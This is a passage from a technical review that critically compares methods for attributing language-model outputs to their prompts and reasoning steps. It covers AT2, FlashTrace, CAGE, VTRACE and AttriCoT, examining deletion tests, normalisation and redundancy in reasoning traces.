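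ContextCite has to repeat the removals for every new output. AT2, the method that learns how much to rely on each attention head, does them only during training. Its score for a source $s$ is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the source, averaged over the output tokens. Training chooses the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ so that the scores predict the effects of random removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 training examples with 32 removals each, about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new output took less than half the time of a single run.

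"Learning to Attribute with Attention" tested AT2 on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, by attributing its final responses to sources. These were the sentences or tokens of its reasoning trace, plus the context if there was one. The test used 400 examples from each of two datasets, one of questions about paragraphs (DROP) and one of survey questions about global issues. The first measure was the fall in the response's log probability after the five highest-scoring sources were removed. The second was the linear datamodeling score, for which random sets of sources were removed and each result was predicted by adding up the scores of the remaining sources. The score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. It checks the scores of all the sources, so it depends less on the first few removals than RISE does.

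AT2 did consistently better than averaging the attention weights or using the size of the gradient. ContextCite's approach needed at least 32 removals per example to roughly match it. Training AT2 on law, logic and mathematics exam questions worked about as well as training it on the test datasets.

These results show that a single pass can predict the direct effects of reasoning sentences on a response. Every removal left the rest of the trace in place, so the results don't show whether a single pass can also find the prompt sentences that influenced those reasoning sentences. AT2 could serve as a base method for iterated attribution, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test this. They also excluded examples in which the model was still reasoning after 4,096 tokens, so the results don't cover the longest traces.

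Attention weights also limit what AT2 can learn. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that these weights miss interactions between sources, and that attention helps produce the whole distribution over next words. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, so AT2 may give a high score to the evidence for "dog" even when the model wrote "cat".

### The fixed trace and the choice of target

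In all these tests, the model reads the prompt with some inputs removed, followed by its original trace, so it cannot reason differently. What the tests measure depends on which probability the experimenter records.

Pan and colleagues record the joint probability of the whole trace and answer. For the apple problem, this is more informative than the probability of the answer alone. Removing "Ann has 12 apples" makes the model much less likely to write "12 − 5 = 7", so the joint probability falls sharply, while the probability of the final "14" alone hardly changes.

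But the test now also measures influence on the wording of the trace. If the trace contains the sentence "The brother's age doesn't matter", removing the age from the prompt makes that sentence less probable. A method that gives the age a high score would then do well on the test, even though the age has no effect on the answer. The instruction "Reason in French" would count as very important for the same reason. We can only tell whether the answer would have changed by letting the model reason again without the deleted input.

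The joint probability is also very small for long traces. A trace of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a joint probability of about 0.0000002, even with the full prompt. Average scores such as 0.348 on MATH are therefore possible only if Pan and colleagues rescaled the probabilities, which the paper doesn't describe. The choice of scale could affect how large the gaps between methods look.

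A more serious problem is that the methods in the comparison were not all used to explain the same text. Pan and colleagues applied the other methods only to the answer, whereas FlashTrace also attributes the trace. The test measured the probability of both the trace and the answer, so FlashTrace was the only method used to explain most of the measured text.

Two other results show how much the choice of target can matter. When Pan and colleagues applied FlashTrace only to the last token on HotpotQA, its RISE rose from 0.033 to 0.214, worse than every other method's score on that task. In a test on 133 Python exercises, they applied FlashTrace to all the generated code, and its RISE was 0.013. Two versions of IFR, which Pan and colleagues describe as attributing only the final line, scored about 0.71. A gap this large probably reflects the difference in targets more than the quality of the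 attributions.

The poor results for leave-one-out support the same conclusion. Leave-one-out is itself a small deletion test, but Pan and colleagues calculated its scores from the answer alone, gave every token in a sentence the same score, and then removed tokens in blocks of 5%. If they had scored each sentence by its effect on the probability of the trace and answer together, and had removed whole sentences, no other method could have caused a larger drop with its first removal. FlashTrace's lead over leave-one-out is therefore weak evidence of which method would be more faithful on equal terms.

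### Damaged text and circular tests

Padding tokens make a prompt unnatural, which may be enough to lower the probability. Petsiuk and colleagues warned about a similar problem with images. When the test adds an oval patch of the photograph to a plain background, a model may classify the patch as a balloon. They considered blurring regions instead of painting them over, but a good classifier could often fill in the missing detail, so they kept the constant colour for deletion.

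Masking some tokens probably does more damage than masking others, so the damage may affect some methods more than others and distort their ranking. For example, masking the first full stop in a text, which Llama 2-7B treats like a start marker, could disrupt the model even though the token means almost nothing. FlashTrace tends to score formatting tokens too highly, and this might then improve its result on the test. Comparing that result with the effect of masking only formatting tokens would show how serious the problem is.

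One remedy is to replace the removed text with plausible text, as ReAGent does when it calculates its scores. Walker and Ewetz did this for whole sentences, using a language model that can fill longer gaps. An experimenter could use the same replacements in a deletion test, where they would keep the prompt readable but add new information. If "Ann has 12 apples" becomes "Ann has 9 apples", the prompt contradicts the recorded trace, and the fall in probability measures the effect of the 9 as well as the loss of the 12. AT2's tests avoid replacement text by preventing the model from attending to the removed tokens. This leaves no strange symbols in the prompt, but such gaps are also unusual in a model's input.

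Evaluation can also be circular when removals are used both to produce the scores and to test them. AT2 learns to predict the effects of random removals, and the linear datamodeling score measures how well it does this on new examples. *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) goes further and uses the quality measures to generate attributions directly. Its method adjusts the order and sizes of the scores to do well on such measures, and the paper reports that it beat seven existing methods by an average of 12% across 12 measures. A method that optimises the measures should do better on them, so the result is convincing only if the measures are right.

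Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence as the effect of removal, so they can reply that predicting this effect is the whole task. They also used AT2 on HotpotQA to keep only the highest-scoring passages, then had the model answer again. Its answers to 4,000 questions improved, and by more than when the passages were chosen using 32 random removals per question. A method that had only learned how models react to damaged text would be unlikely to improve the answers. However, the experiment scored passages from the prompt and did not follow influence through a long reasoning trace.

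## Comparisons that change only the number of attribution steps

FlashTrace did better than IFR on most deletion tests, but it differs from IFR both in the number of attribution steps and in merging the answer into a single target. To isolate the effect of iteration, one has to keep the base method's scores the same and change only how far back they are traced. CAGE allows this comparison because single-pass attribution uses one row of the same table of scores.

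### CAGE with five base methods

Walker and Ewetz ran both versions with five base methods, four models and three datasets, using 500 prompts from each dataset. The datasets were MoreHopQA; Math, the arithmetic word problems from their coverage test; and Facts, in which the model has to list three of nine statements from its prompt. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens in order of attribution score. CAGE had the better mean in all 120 comparisons, counting RISE and MAS separately. On average, it improved these scores by 11% on MoreHopQA and Facts and by 16% on Math.

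The 120 comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same prompts and MAS includes RISE. But the direction of the result is the same in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

How much CAGE helps depends on the base method. The two middle columns of the table below give RISE for Qwen 3 8B on MoreHopQA, with the standard deviation across prompts. The last column gives the average relative decrease in RISE over all 12 combinations.

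| Base method | Single pass | CAGE | Average fall in RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.305 ± 0.14 | 0.230 ± 0.09 | 17% |
| ReAGent | 0.307 ± 0.14 | 0.233 ± 0.10 | 19% |
| Context length probing | 0.249 ± 0.10 | 0.236 ± 0.10 | 4% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 ± 0.15 | 0.361 ± 0.13 | 7% |
| Integrated gradients times attention | 0.383 ± 0.15 | 0.369 ± 0.14 | 6% |

With 500 prompts, these standard deviations give a standard error of about 0.006 for each mean. The gain of 0.075 for leave-one-out is far too large to be noise. The gain of 0.014 for integrated gradients times attention is about one and a half standard errors of the difference if we treat the two means as independent. Both versions used the same prompts, so the comparison is probably more precise than that, but Walker and Ewetz don't report how the difference varied from prompt to prompt.

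Coverage showed the same pattern. Iteration seems to help most where a single pass reacts weakly to the prompt because the trace keeps the answer nearly certain. With CAGE, leave-one-out, ReAGent and context length probing score within 0.006 of one another on MoreHopQA. The gradient methods still do much worse, and even with CAGE neither matches single-pass context length probing. On this task, changing the base method would therefore improve on single-pass integrated gradients more (0.395 to 0.249) than adding CAGE would (0.395 to 0.361).

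In one case, integrated gradients on the word problems with Llama 3 8B, CAGE improved the deletion scores but not coverage. MAS improved from 0.603 to 0.508, while coverage fell slightly, from 0.160 to 0.151. RISE improved only from 0.429 to 0.412, so most of the gain in MAS came from a smaller mismatch penalty. CAGE's attribution scores matched the drops in probability better, but they ordered the sentences only slightly better and gave no more of the needed sentences a fair share.

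It is also unclear whether the test measured the probability of the explained sentence or of the whole response, because Walker and Ewetz call the measured quantity both "output probability" and "generation probability". The leave-one-out results suggest it was the whole response. Single-pass leave-one-out ranks prompt sentences by how much removing each one lowers the probability of the explained sentence, and it uses the same replacement tokens as the test. If the test measured only that sentence, no method could beat leave-one-out on the first deletion, so CAGE's one-quarter reduction in RISE would have had to come entirely from later deletions.

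If the test did measure the whole response, the single pass explained only the last part of the measured text, which gave CAGE the same advantage that FlashTrace had in Pan and colleagues' main comparisons. Rerunning the test with single-pass attribution applied to every sentence of the response would show how much of CAGE's gain remains.

### The gain depends on normalisation

Walker and Ewetz also tested CAGE with looser restrictions on its scores, using 100 MoreHopQA prompts, two base methods and two sizes of Qwen 3. The table gives MAS.

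| Base method and model | Single pass | CAGE | Rows not normalised | Negative scores also kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, 8B | 0.360 | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| Leave-one-out, 14B | 0.253 | 0.179 | 0.205 | 0.254 |
| Gradients times attention, 8B | 0.464 | 0.444 | 0.441 | 0.451 |
| Gradients times attention, 14B | 0.438 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 |

Walker and Ewetz conclude that loosening either restriction "consistently degrades performance". That is true for leave-one-out, but for integrated gradients times attention, the version without normalised rows did slightly better on the 8B model and equally well on the 14B model. With 100 prompts, the standard error is around 0.015, so these versions are effectively tied.

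For leave-one-out on the 14B model, adding up paths improved the ranking of prompt sentences only when the rows were normalised. RISE was 0.139 for CAGE, 0.183 for CAGE without normalised rows and 0.179 for a single pass. This may be because a leave-one-out score is a fall in log probability, which adds up over the tokens of a sentence. Long or unusual reasoning steps can therefore have very large raw scores and dominate the sum over paths, whereas normalisation gives every step the same total to pass on.

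The 100 prompts in this test were not typical of the 500 in the main test. Single-pass leave-one-out with Qwen 3 8B has a RISE of 0.241 on the 100 prompts and 0.305 on the 500, a difference of nearly five standard errors. That difference is larger than CAGE's gain on the 100 prompts, so the scores are comparable only within each test.

### Zero to three hops in FlashTrace

CAGE compares a single pass only with the full path sum, so its results don't show how many hops are needed. Pan and colleagues varied the number of hops in FlashTrace on MoreHopQA.

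| Hops | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

In Pan and colleagues' results, the first hop improves MAS by 0.004 and makes RISE worse by 0.001. Both changes are well below the standard error of roughly 0.01 that one would expect with 100 prompts, so they don't support the paper's claims that attribution without hops "performs poorly" and that one hop "significantly improves faithfulness". After three hops, MAS is back where it started and RISE is slightly worse. Pan and colleagues suggest that noise builds up with each hop, which is possible, but the scores vary so little that the differences could be measurement noise.

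On this task, FlashTrace with no hops already has its whole lead over IFR in RISE and 0.019 of its 0.023 lead in MAS. Most of the lead must therefore come from something other than the hops, most likely the merged target. Pan and colleagues introduced merging to save time, and it is unclear why it also improves the ranking.

Over the same 100 prompts, the trace's share of the score fell after the first hop and the prompt's share rose, as intended. But, as with recovery, a larger share for the prompt doesn't help unless the ranking of its tokens also improves, and here it apparently did not.

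MoreHopQA may be an easy case for a single pass, because an answer token can often draw directly on a name or date in the prompt. A hop should matter more in variable tracking, where FlashTrace's recovery rate was also furthest ahead of IFR's. Pan and colleagues report no hop ablation for variable tracking, so their results don't show whether the gain came from the hop or from merging the answer. FlashTrace took less than a second per prompt on MoreHopQA, so running the variable-tracking prompts with zero hops would take little compute. Adding hops for the longer chains would also be informative, since recovery falls as the chain grows.

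### Tracing every reasoning token separately

A slower experiment gives better evidence for iteration. Pan and colleagues applied IFR to every reasoning token individually and passed each token's score back to the text that had contributed to that token. They ran this method, which they call the exhaustive token-level rollout, on the same 100 MoreHopQA prompts.

| Method | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
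| IFR, single pass | 0.146 | 0.228 |
| FlashTrace, no hops | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| FlashTrace, one hop | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| IFR, every reasoning token traced | 0.116 | 0.193 |

The rollout improves RISE by about 21% and MAS by about 15% over single-pass IFR. Both use the same base method, so the comparison measures fairly directly what iteration adds. The RISE improvement of 0.030 is at least two standard errors, so the effect is probably real.

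Pan and colleagues use the rollout for a different purpose, to show that FlashTrace comes close to an exact trace in a fraction of the time. They say that FlashTrace "matches" the rollout, though its RISE is 10% higher. They also say that FlashTrace cuts the time from hours to seconds, but on these prompts the rollout took 11.2 seconds and FlashTrace took 0.72, so the rollout is fast enough to use on traces of this length.

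The rollout gained from iteration and FlashTrace did not, possibly in part because FlashTrace started from a better score. Merging had already brought its RISE score to 0.127 before the first hop, leaving less room for improvement. The rollout's score is only 0.011 better than that, about one standard error.

The other likely reason is that merging the trace discards information that a second step needs. One MoreHopQA question asks for the number of letters between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. The prompt names the director as Martha Coolidge, and the answer is 4. Suppose the answer draws mainly on the tokens in the trace that spell "Martha". The rollout follows those tokens back to the director's name in the prompt. FlashTrace adds their vectors to those of every other reasoning token that received any score, then identifies the prompt tokens that contributed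 to the total. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel in the sum, while components that many tokens share accumulate. The second step may then find text that informed the trace in general, such as the wording of the question, instead of the director's name.

Longer paths are a less likely explanation. The rollout can follow longer paths than FlashTrace with one hop, but FlashTrace did no better with two or three hops. CAGE's results also fit the idea that separate rows matter, since CAGE keeps a row for each sentence and improved all five of its base methods. But CAGE uses different base methods, so the comparison with FlashTrace is only suggestive.

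### VTRACE and the image behind the answer

*Tracing the Evidence* introduced VTRACE in September 2026 for vision-language models, which read an image as a series of tokens, one for each small patch. VTRACE keeps a row for every token and sums over all paths. In one example, a model's reasoning refers to an officer's cap in a photograph. Direct attribution ranked the patch with the cap 164th out of 176. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and summing over all paths raised it to 2nd, because many reasoning tokens, such as "wearing" and "badge", each contributed a little.

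Like FlashTrace, VTRACE takes its direct scores from the vectors that attention moves between tokens. Let $\Delta_j^{\ell}$ be what attention in layer $\ell$ adds to the vector of token $j$, and $\alpha_{ji}^{\ell h}$ the weight that head $h$ gives to the earlier token $i$. The direct score is

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\max\big(0,\ \sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{\ell h}\,\langle \tilde f_i^{\,\ell h},\, \Delta_j^{\ell}\rangle\big)}{\lVert \Delta_j^{\ell}\rVert_2} .$$

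Here $L$ is the number of layers and $\tilde f_i^{\,\ell h}$ is the vector that token $i$ supplies. VTRACE first subtracts the average over all image tokens from each image token's vector, and the average over all prompt words from each prompt word's vector, so anything that every image patch supplies equally cancels out. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when the supplied vector points in the same direction as the update.

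VTRACE divides all these scores by the largest one and combines them with Leo Katz's 1953 formula for measuring social status. The formula is CAGE's path sum with a factor $\gamma$ for each edge, so the product for a path of three edges is multiplied by $\gamma^3$. The default, $\gamma = 1$, does not discount long paths and gave the strongest results. The rows do not sum to 1, so the totals could grow as they did in Walker and Ewetz's unnormalised tests, but presumably most scores are so far below the largest that the products shrink quickly.

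VTRACE computes a token's final score by multiplying its path sum, which is its total influence on the explained text, by 1 plus the total influence that reached it from earlier text. If a question word has an influence of 0.2 and has received 0.5, its score is 0.3. An image patch at the very start, with an influence of 0.25 and nothing before it, scores only 0.25. This method makes sense for finding tokens that much of the information passed through, but it can credit a question word for information that came from the image.

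### Putting image and text on one scale

Image tokens tend to score much lower than text tokens. In one case where a model correctly counted two dogs, neither IFR nor FlashTrace put a single image patch among its ten highest-scoring tokens. VTRACE corrects for this by measuring how far the log probability of the response falls when it masks the whole image ($D_I$), the whole text prompt ($D_T$) or both ($D_{IT}$). It then divides the joint effect by the Shapley rule, which averages over the two orders in which one could remove them. The image's part is

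$$\phi_I = \tfrac12\,\big(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T\big) .$$

If the falls were 30 for the image, 50 for the text and 100 for both, the image would get ½ (30 + 100 − 50) = 40 and the text would get 60. VTRACE then multiplies all the image scores by the same number so that they make up 40% of the total. This changes where the image patches rank relative to the words, but not their order among themselves.

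This calibration uses nearly the same measurement as a deletion test, so evaluating it with a deletion test is somewhat circular. The effect was small in the ablation, though. The ablation's two joint columns rank patches and words together. In an insertion test, the experimenter starts from a fully damaged input and restores the highest-scoring tokens first, so a higher test result is better.

| Version | Image only, insertion | Image only, deletion | Joint, insertion | Joint, deletion |
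|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting averages | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without calibration | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |

Removing the indirect paths worsened VTRACE's scores by far the most. Without them, its joint scores are worse than those of single-pass IFR, which averages 0.536 for insertion and 0.249 for deletion over the paper's six benchmarks. Iteration made a weak base method strong, as it did with leave-one-out in CAGE.

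Some of this gain may have little to do with the reasoning trace. VTRACE also traces paths within the prompt, which CAGE excludes. In these tests, the image came before the question, so the question's words could take in information from the image, and indirect paths would pass the credit those words received back to the image patches. The main tests also explained the whole response, including the trace, so the reasoning tokens were already targets even without indirect paths. An ablation that removed only the paths through generated text would show how much the trace contributes.

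On the full comparison with Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE had the best RISE on all six benchmarks. These are the joint averages.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| FlowTracer | 0.526 | 0.253 |
| IFR | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| FlashTrace | 0.573 | 0.224 |
| VTRACE | 0.614 | 0.182 |

FlowTracer, also an iterated method, treats attention weights as capacities in a network and scores each token by the flow it carries to the answer. It did slightly worse than single-pass IFR, so following influence through the trace does not make up for every weakness in the underlying scores.

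VTRACE led less consistently on other models. With InternVL3.5-8B, for example, attention rollout ranked image patches better on a set of visual puzzles, with an insertion score of 0.622 against VTRACE's 0.617.

### Why one method needs many hops

*Tracing the Evidence* also varied the length of the paths. Direct scores gave the image 0.7% of the credit for the answer. Paths of up to two edges raised this to 1.6%, paths of up to eight edges to 6.2%, and the full sum to 8.5%. Longer paths also improved the insertion and deletion scores for both image patches and question words. FlashTrace, by contrast, gained almost nothing from its first hop and nothing from later ones.

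A hop covers very different distances in VTRACE and FlashTrace. In VTRACE, a hop moves credit from one token to another, and 58% of a token's direct credit goes to the 20 tokens just before it. In a trace of several hundred tokens, credit therefore takes many hops to reach the prompt. FlashTrace makes the whole trace its target at the first hop, so it can reach the prompt from every reasoning token at once. The best number of hops for one method is therefore a poor guide to the best number for another, and neither number measures how many reasoning steps the model needed.

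*Tracing the Evidence* also applied the Katz sum to IFR's scores. IFR did best with $\gamma$ at about 0.5, so it benefited from indirect paths, but only when longer ones counted for less. IFR also improved in the exhaustive rollout, once each token's score was passed back along its own paths.

Even a sum over all paths can miss evidence. One case study used a photograph of a player at a table. VTRACE found the balls that mattered but also gave credit to the player and the edge of the table, and AttnLRP agreed slightly better with a test that blurred the image patch by patch. *Tracing the Evidence* suggests that VTRACE can overlook parts of an image that the written reasoning does not clearly reflect.

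## Removing single reasoning steps while the rest of the text is held fixed

Iterated attribution depends on its scores for the links between one reasoning step and the next. Researchers can measure these links directly by removing one prompt sentence or reasoning step, leaving the rest of the text in place, and recording how much less probable each later step becomes.

In the apple problem, one could delete the step "12 − 5 = 7" and run the model over the remaining text. A single run gives the probability of every later token, so it shows the effect on both the second step and the answer. Repeating this for every sentence gives a matrix with a row for each removed sentence and a column for each later step. Every entry is a direct effect, because the steps in between are held fixed.

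### AttriCoT

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) built a method called AttriCoT on this procedure. It divides the text into units of any size the user chooses. In the experiments, a prompt unit was a sentence or a line, and a reasoning unit was the text between two blank lines. If a trace had more than 100 units, they merged neighbouring units until 100 were left. The final answer, which often runs to several paragraphs, had its own units.

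For each generated unit $y_t$, AttriCoT uses a linear structural equation:

$$\ell(y_t) = \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau<t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau) + \gamma_t + u_t .$$

Here $\ell(y_t)$ is the log probability of unit $y_t$ averaged over its tokens, so that long steps don't get large scores just because they are long. The indicator $I$ is 1 if a unit is in the text and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient $\alpha_{s,t}$ is the influence of prompt unit $x_s$, and $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the influence of an earlier generated unit $y_\tau$. The last two terms are a constant and an error.

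AttriCoT uses regression to find the coefficients that best fit the log probabilities from all the runs. The regression can include a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero, but Wei and colleagues set this penalty to zero in their experiments. The default version also removes only one unit at a time, so with no penalty the coefficients can be calculated directly from the log probabilities.

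To see why, suppose $p$ units come before the target. Let $L_0$ be the target's log probability with the full text, and $L_j$ its log probability without unit $j$. The runs give $p+1$ values, and the equation has $p+1$ unknowns, one score per unit plus the constant. With the full text, the scores and the constant must add up to $L_0$. Removing unit $j$ takes away only its score, so the rest must add up to $L_j$. The score of unit $j$ is therefore exactly

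$$L_0 - L_j .$$

This is leave-one-out removal, applied to every step instead of only to the answer. Removing a unit after the target gives $L_0$ again. Wei and colleagues interpret the constant as the log probability of the target with no text before it. The default version computes the constant by subtracting all the single-unit scores from $L_0$, without measuring that probability, so the constant can be far off if units interact.

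The equations also can't be chained as written, because the left side contains a step's probability, while the right side only indicates whether earlier steps are present. Deleting "Ann has 12 apples" makes "12 − 5 = 7" less probable, but the answer's equation has no term for a step that is present but improbable. CAGE avoids this problem by converting scores into shares. Wei and colleagues don't add up paths, so their matrix describes only direct effects.

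### Comparison with sentence masking and prompting

The closest existing method is in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025). *Thought Anchors* stops every attention head in every layer from attending to one sentence of the trace. For each later token, it measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the masked sentence. The effect on a later sentence is the average of the logarithms of these divergences over its tokens.

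This sentence-masking method measures any change in the model's predictions, while AttriCoT measures only changes in the probability of the words the model wrote. If the model wrote "cat", and masking a sentence moves probability from "dog" to "horse" but leaves the probability of "cat" unchanged, sentence masking gives a positive score and AttriCoT gives zero.

Wei and colleagues compared the methods on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Three were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and the fourth was Qwen3 8B. The five datasets covered school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH500), science questions (GPQA), questions from 14 subjects (MMLU-Pro) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). For each generated unit, they removed the highest-scoring earlier units, up to 20% of them, and recorded how far the unit's average log probability fell. They reported the area under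 the curve of this fall, so a higher score is better, unlike with RISE.

They also asked language models to rank the earlier units by importance. The table gives the results on GSM8K, with the best prompted ranking for each model. AttriCoT "with pairs" also removes some units two at a time.

| Method | R1-Llama 8B | R1-Qwen 14B | R1-Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
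| AttriCoT with pairs | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| Sentence masking, no logarithm | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Sentence masking, with logarithm | 183.3 | 169.5 | 116.1 | 98.5 |
| Best prompted ranking | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |

Wei and colleagues summarise these results as an improvement of "up to 15-30%" over sentence masking and 70–165% over prompting. AttriCoT's lead is smaller against the strongest competitors, at 3% to 19% over masking without the logarithm and 41% to 131% over the best prompted ranking. On the logic puzzles, AttriCoT and sentence masking are nearly tied for three of the four models, and masking is very slightly ahead for Qwen3 8B.

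The logarithm is in the *Thought Anchors* paper but not in its published code. The logarithm probably makes the results worse because it gives too much weight to tiny changes. Suppose masking one sentence causes divergences of 1 and 0.0001 in two later tokens, and masking another causes 0.02 in both. The first sentence has an average effect 25 times as large, but averaging the logarithms ranks the second higher.

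AttriCoT's lead over sentence masking comes partly from the test's design. Wei and colleagues adapted sentence masking to use the same units and removal method as AttriCoT, so the two differ mainly in the quantity they record. The test measures the same fall in log probability that AttriCoT uses as its score, so no method can beat AttriCoT on the first removal. The result is still informative about later removals, because scores from single removals could have failed badly once several units were missing.

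The weak results of the prompted rankings are harder to explain away, because the prompted models included the reasoning model itself and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, and some prompts included an example of AttriCoT's output. Prompted rankings reflect how plausible it seems that a step mattered, and here they poorly predicted the effect of removing those steps. Wei and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation and changes attention weights in a single layer, but it did no better than the strongest prompts.

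### When several steps support the same value

AttriCoT has the same weakness as leave-one-out when information is repeated. Suppose the model works out that Ann has 7 apples left, checks the subtraction, and states the 7 once more before writing "7 × 2 = 14". Suppose also that this last step has a probability of 0.98 if at least one of the three statements is present, and 0.05 if none is. Removing any one statement leaves the probability at 0.98, so each scores zero, even though removing all three lowers the log probability by about 3.

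Long traces contain a lot of repetition. In one trace that Bogdan and colleagues analysed, the model converted a number to decimal and got 419,430. By the time it rechecked the addition, five earlier sentences contained that figure. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or altering single steps revealed little about what makes a step important. It attributes this to redundancy, since the model could still recover the correct answer from other steps.

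Removing pairs of units partly solves the problem. If only two statements contained the 7, removing both would reveal their joint effect of 3. But AttriCoT's equation only adds scores, so it can't give each statement a score of 0 and the pair a score of 3, as it would need to do to match the runs. If the prediction for the full text stays fixed, the best fit gives each statement a score of 1. If three statements contain the 7, removing any two leaves one behind, so all the scores stay at zero.

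AttriCoT also tests few of the possible pairs. In a text of 50 units, the version with pairs samples 50 of the 1,225 pairs, so it has a 4% chance of testing a particular redundant pair. This may be why doubling the number of runs improved the results by about 1% at most, and made them very slightly worse for two models on MATH500.

Shapley values handle this case better. A statement's Shapley value is the average increase in log probability from adding it, taken over every order in which the three statements can be added one at a time. The first statement added raises the log probability by 3, and the other two add nothing. Each statement is first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1, and the three values sum to the full effect.

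An exact calculation is infeasible for whole traces because it requires the model's output for every subset of the earlier units, and 100 units have about $10^{30}$ subsets. Sampling random orders takes fewer runs, but each order still takes about as many runs as there are units. An exact calculation is easy for a few chosen statements, such as all those that mention the 7, since three statements have only eight subsets.

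Text has a fixed order, while Shapley values average over all orders. This mismatch matters less than it seems, because the remaining statements always keep their original positions and the orders only determine how to average over subsets. But some subsets are texts the model would hardly ever write, such as one that includes the check "5 + 7 = 12, so 7 is right" without the subtraction it checks.

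The objection also matters for tracing where the value came from. If the model restated the 7 because it had already calculated it, the first statement produced the other two. If only the order of the text were allowed, the first statement would get the whole 3 and its repetitions nothing. Equal shares reasonably describe what "7 × 2 = 14" could draw on, but they are misleading for someone trying to find the step that introduced an error.

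### Corrupting a step instead of removing it

Another way to test a step is to make it false. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed steps such as "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32" and measured the model's confidence in the correct answer. Their measure of confidence is the margin $m$, the raw score (logit) of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong answer. They call the relative loss Normalized Logit Difference Decay, or NLDD:

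$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|} .$$

If the margin falls from 8 to 4, NLDD is 50. A negative value means the model became more confident after the corruption. Ye, Wong and colleagues first divide both margins by a constant that reflects how much a model's logits vary, which they say makes models comparable. But the constant cancels in the fraction, so it has no effect on NLDD.

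The experiments used three instruction-tuned models and 100 examples of each task. The tasks included GSM8K and PrOntoQA, which asks for deductions about invented categories. All three models answered at least 99% of the examples correctly.

| Model | NLDD, PrOntoQA | NLDD, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −52.5 | 61.5 |

Ye, Wong and colleagues conclude that Gemma does not rely on its written reasoning in PrOntoQA, although its answers are nearly always right. The experiment can't establish this because it also deletes every step after the corrupted one, so the change in confidence could come from the error, the missing steps or both. They acknowledge that a low score may only mean that the earlier steps were already sufficient.

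The kind of error could matter too. One corruption changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". The negation might push a model towards answering "False". Where "False" is correct, this would raise the model's confidence in the correct answer, but the increase would not show that the model ignored the reasoning. Reporting results separately for questions whose correct answer is "True" and those whose correct answer is "False" would test this.

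They also define a "reasoning horizon" as the step where corruption does the most damage. They report that it falls at 70–85% of the chain and that later steps have little or negative effect. In their table, however, it ranges from step 5 of 8 to the last step, where it falls for two of the three models on PrOntoQA. This is weak evidence for a common horizon, or for the suggestion that the last 15–30% of a trace can be cut safely.

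*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced each step that seemed to contribute little with a step of the same length from another problem, keeping the later steps in place. Across 1,733 cases, this damaged the answer slightly less than replacing a nearby step did. Most answers already had a probability close to 1, which left little room for a difference. The exception was PrOntoQA, where replacing these steps lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points. A deduction in PrOntoQA often depends on one particular earlier step, so the rest of the trace can't easily make up for its loss.

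Keeping the later steps has a drawback as well. If the trace says "12 − 5 = 8" and then continues with "7 × 2 = 14", the later step still contains the correct 7, and the model can treat the 8 as a slip. A small effect then shows that the later text was enough for the answer, but the original subtraction may still have mattered when the model wrote it.

### What the matrices show about dependence between steps

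In Wei and colleagues' matrices, a step's influence drops quickly over the next few steps and then levels off into a long tail. This fits VTRACE's finding that most direct credit goes to the tokens just before. Influence decayed at a similar rate in all four models, except that it decayed noticeably more slowly in Qwen3 8B on the logic puzzles.

The tail can contain meaningful links between sentences. Bogdan and colleagues used sentence masking to study a trace in which a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20 bits, from five digits of four bits each. Sentence 12 was a plan to check this. The model got 19 bits by another method in sentence 41, restated the earlier 20, and repeated the new result in sentence 43. Sentence 65 was a question about the discrepancy, and sentence 66 gave a possible explanation, that leading zeros don't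 count. The matrix had local peaks for the effect of sentence 12 on sentences 43 and 66, and of sentence 43 on sentence 65.

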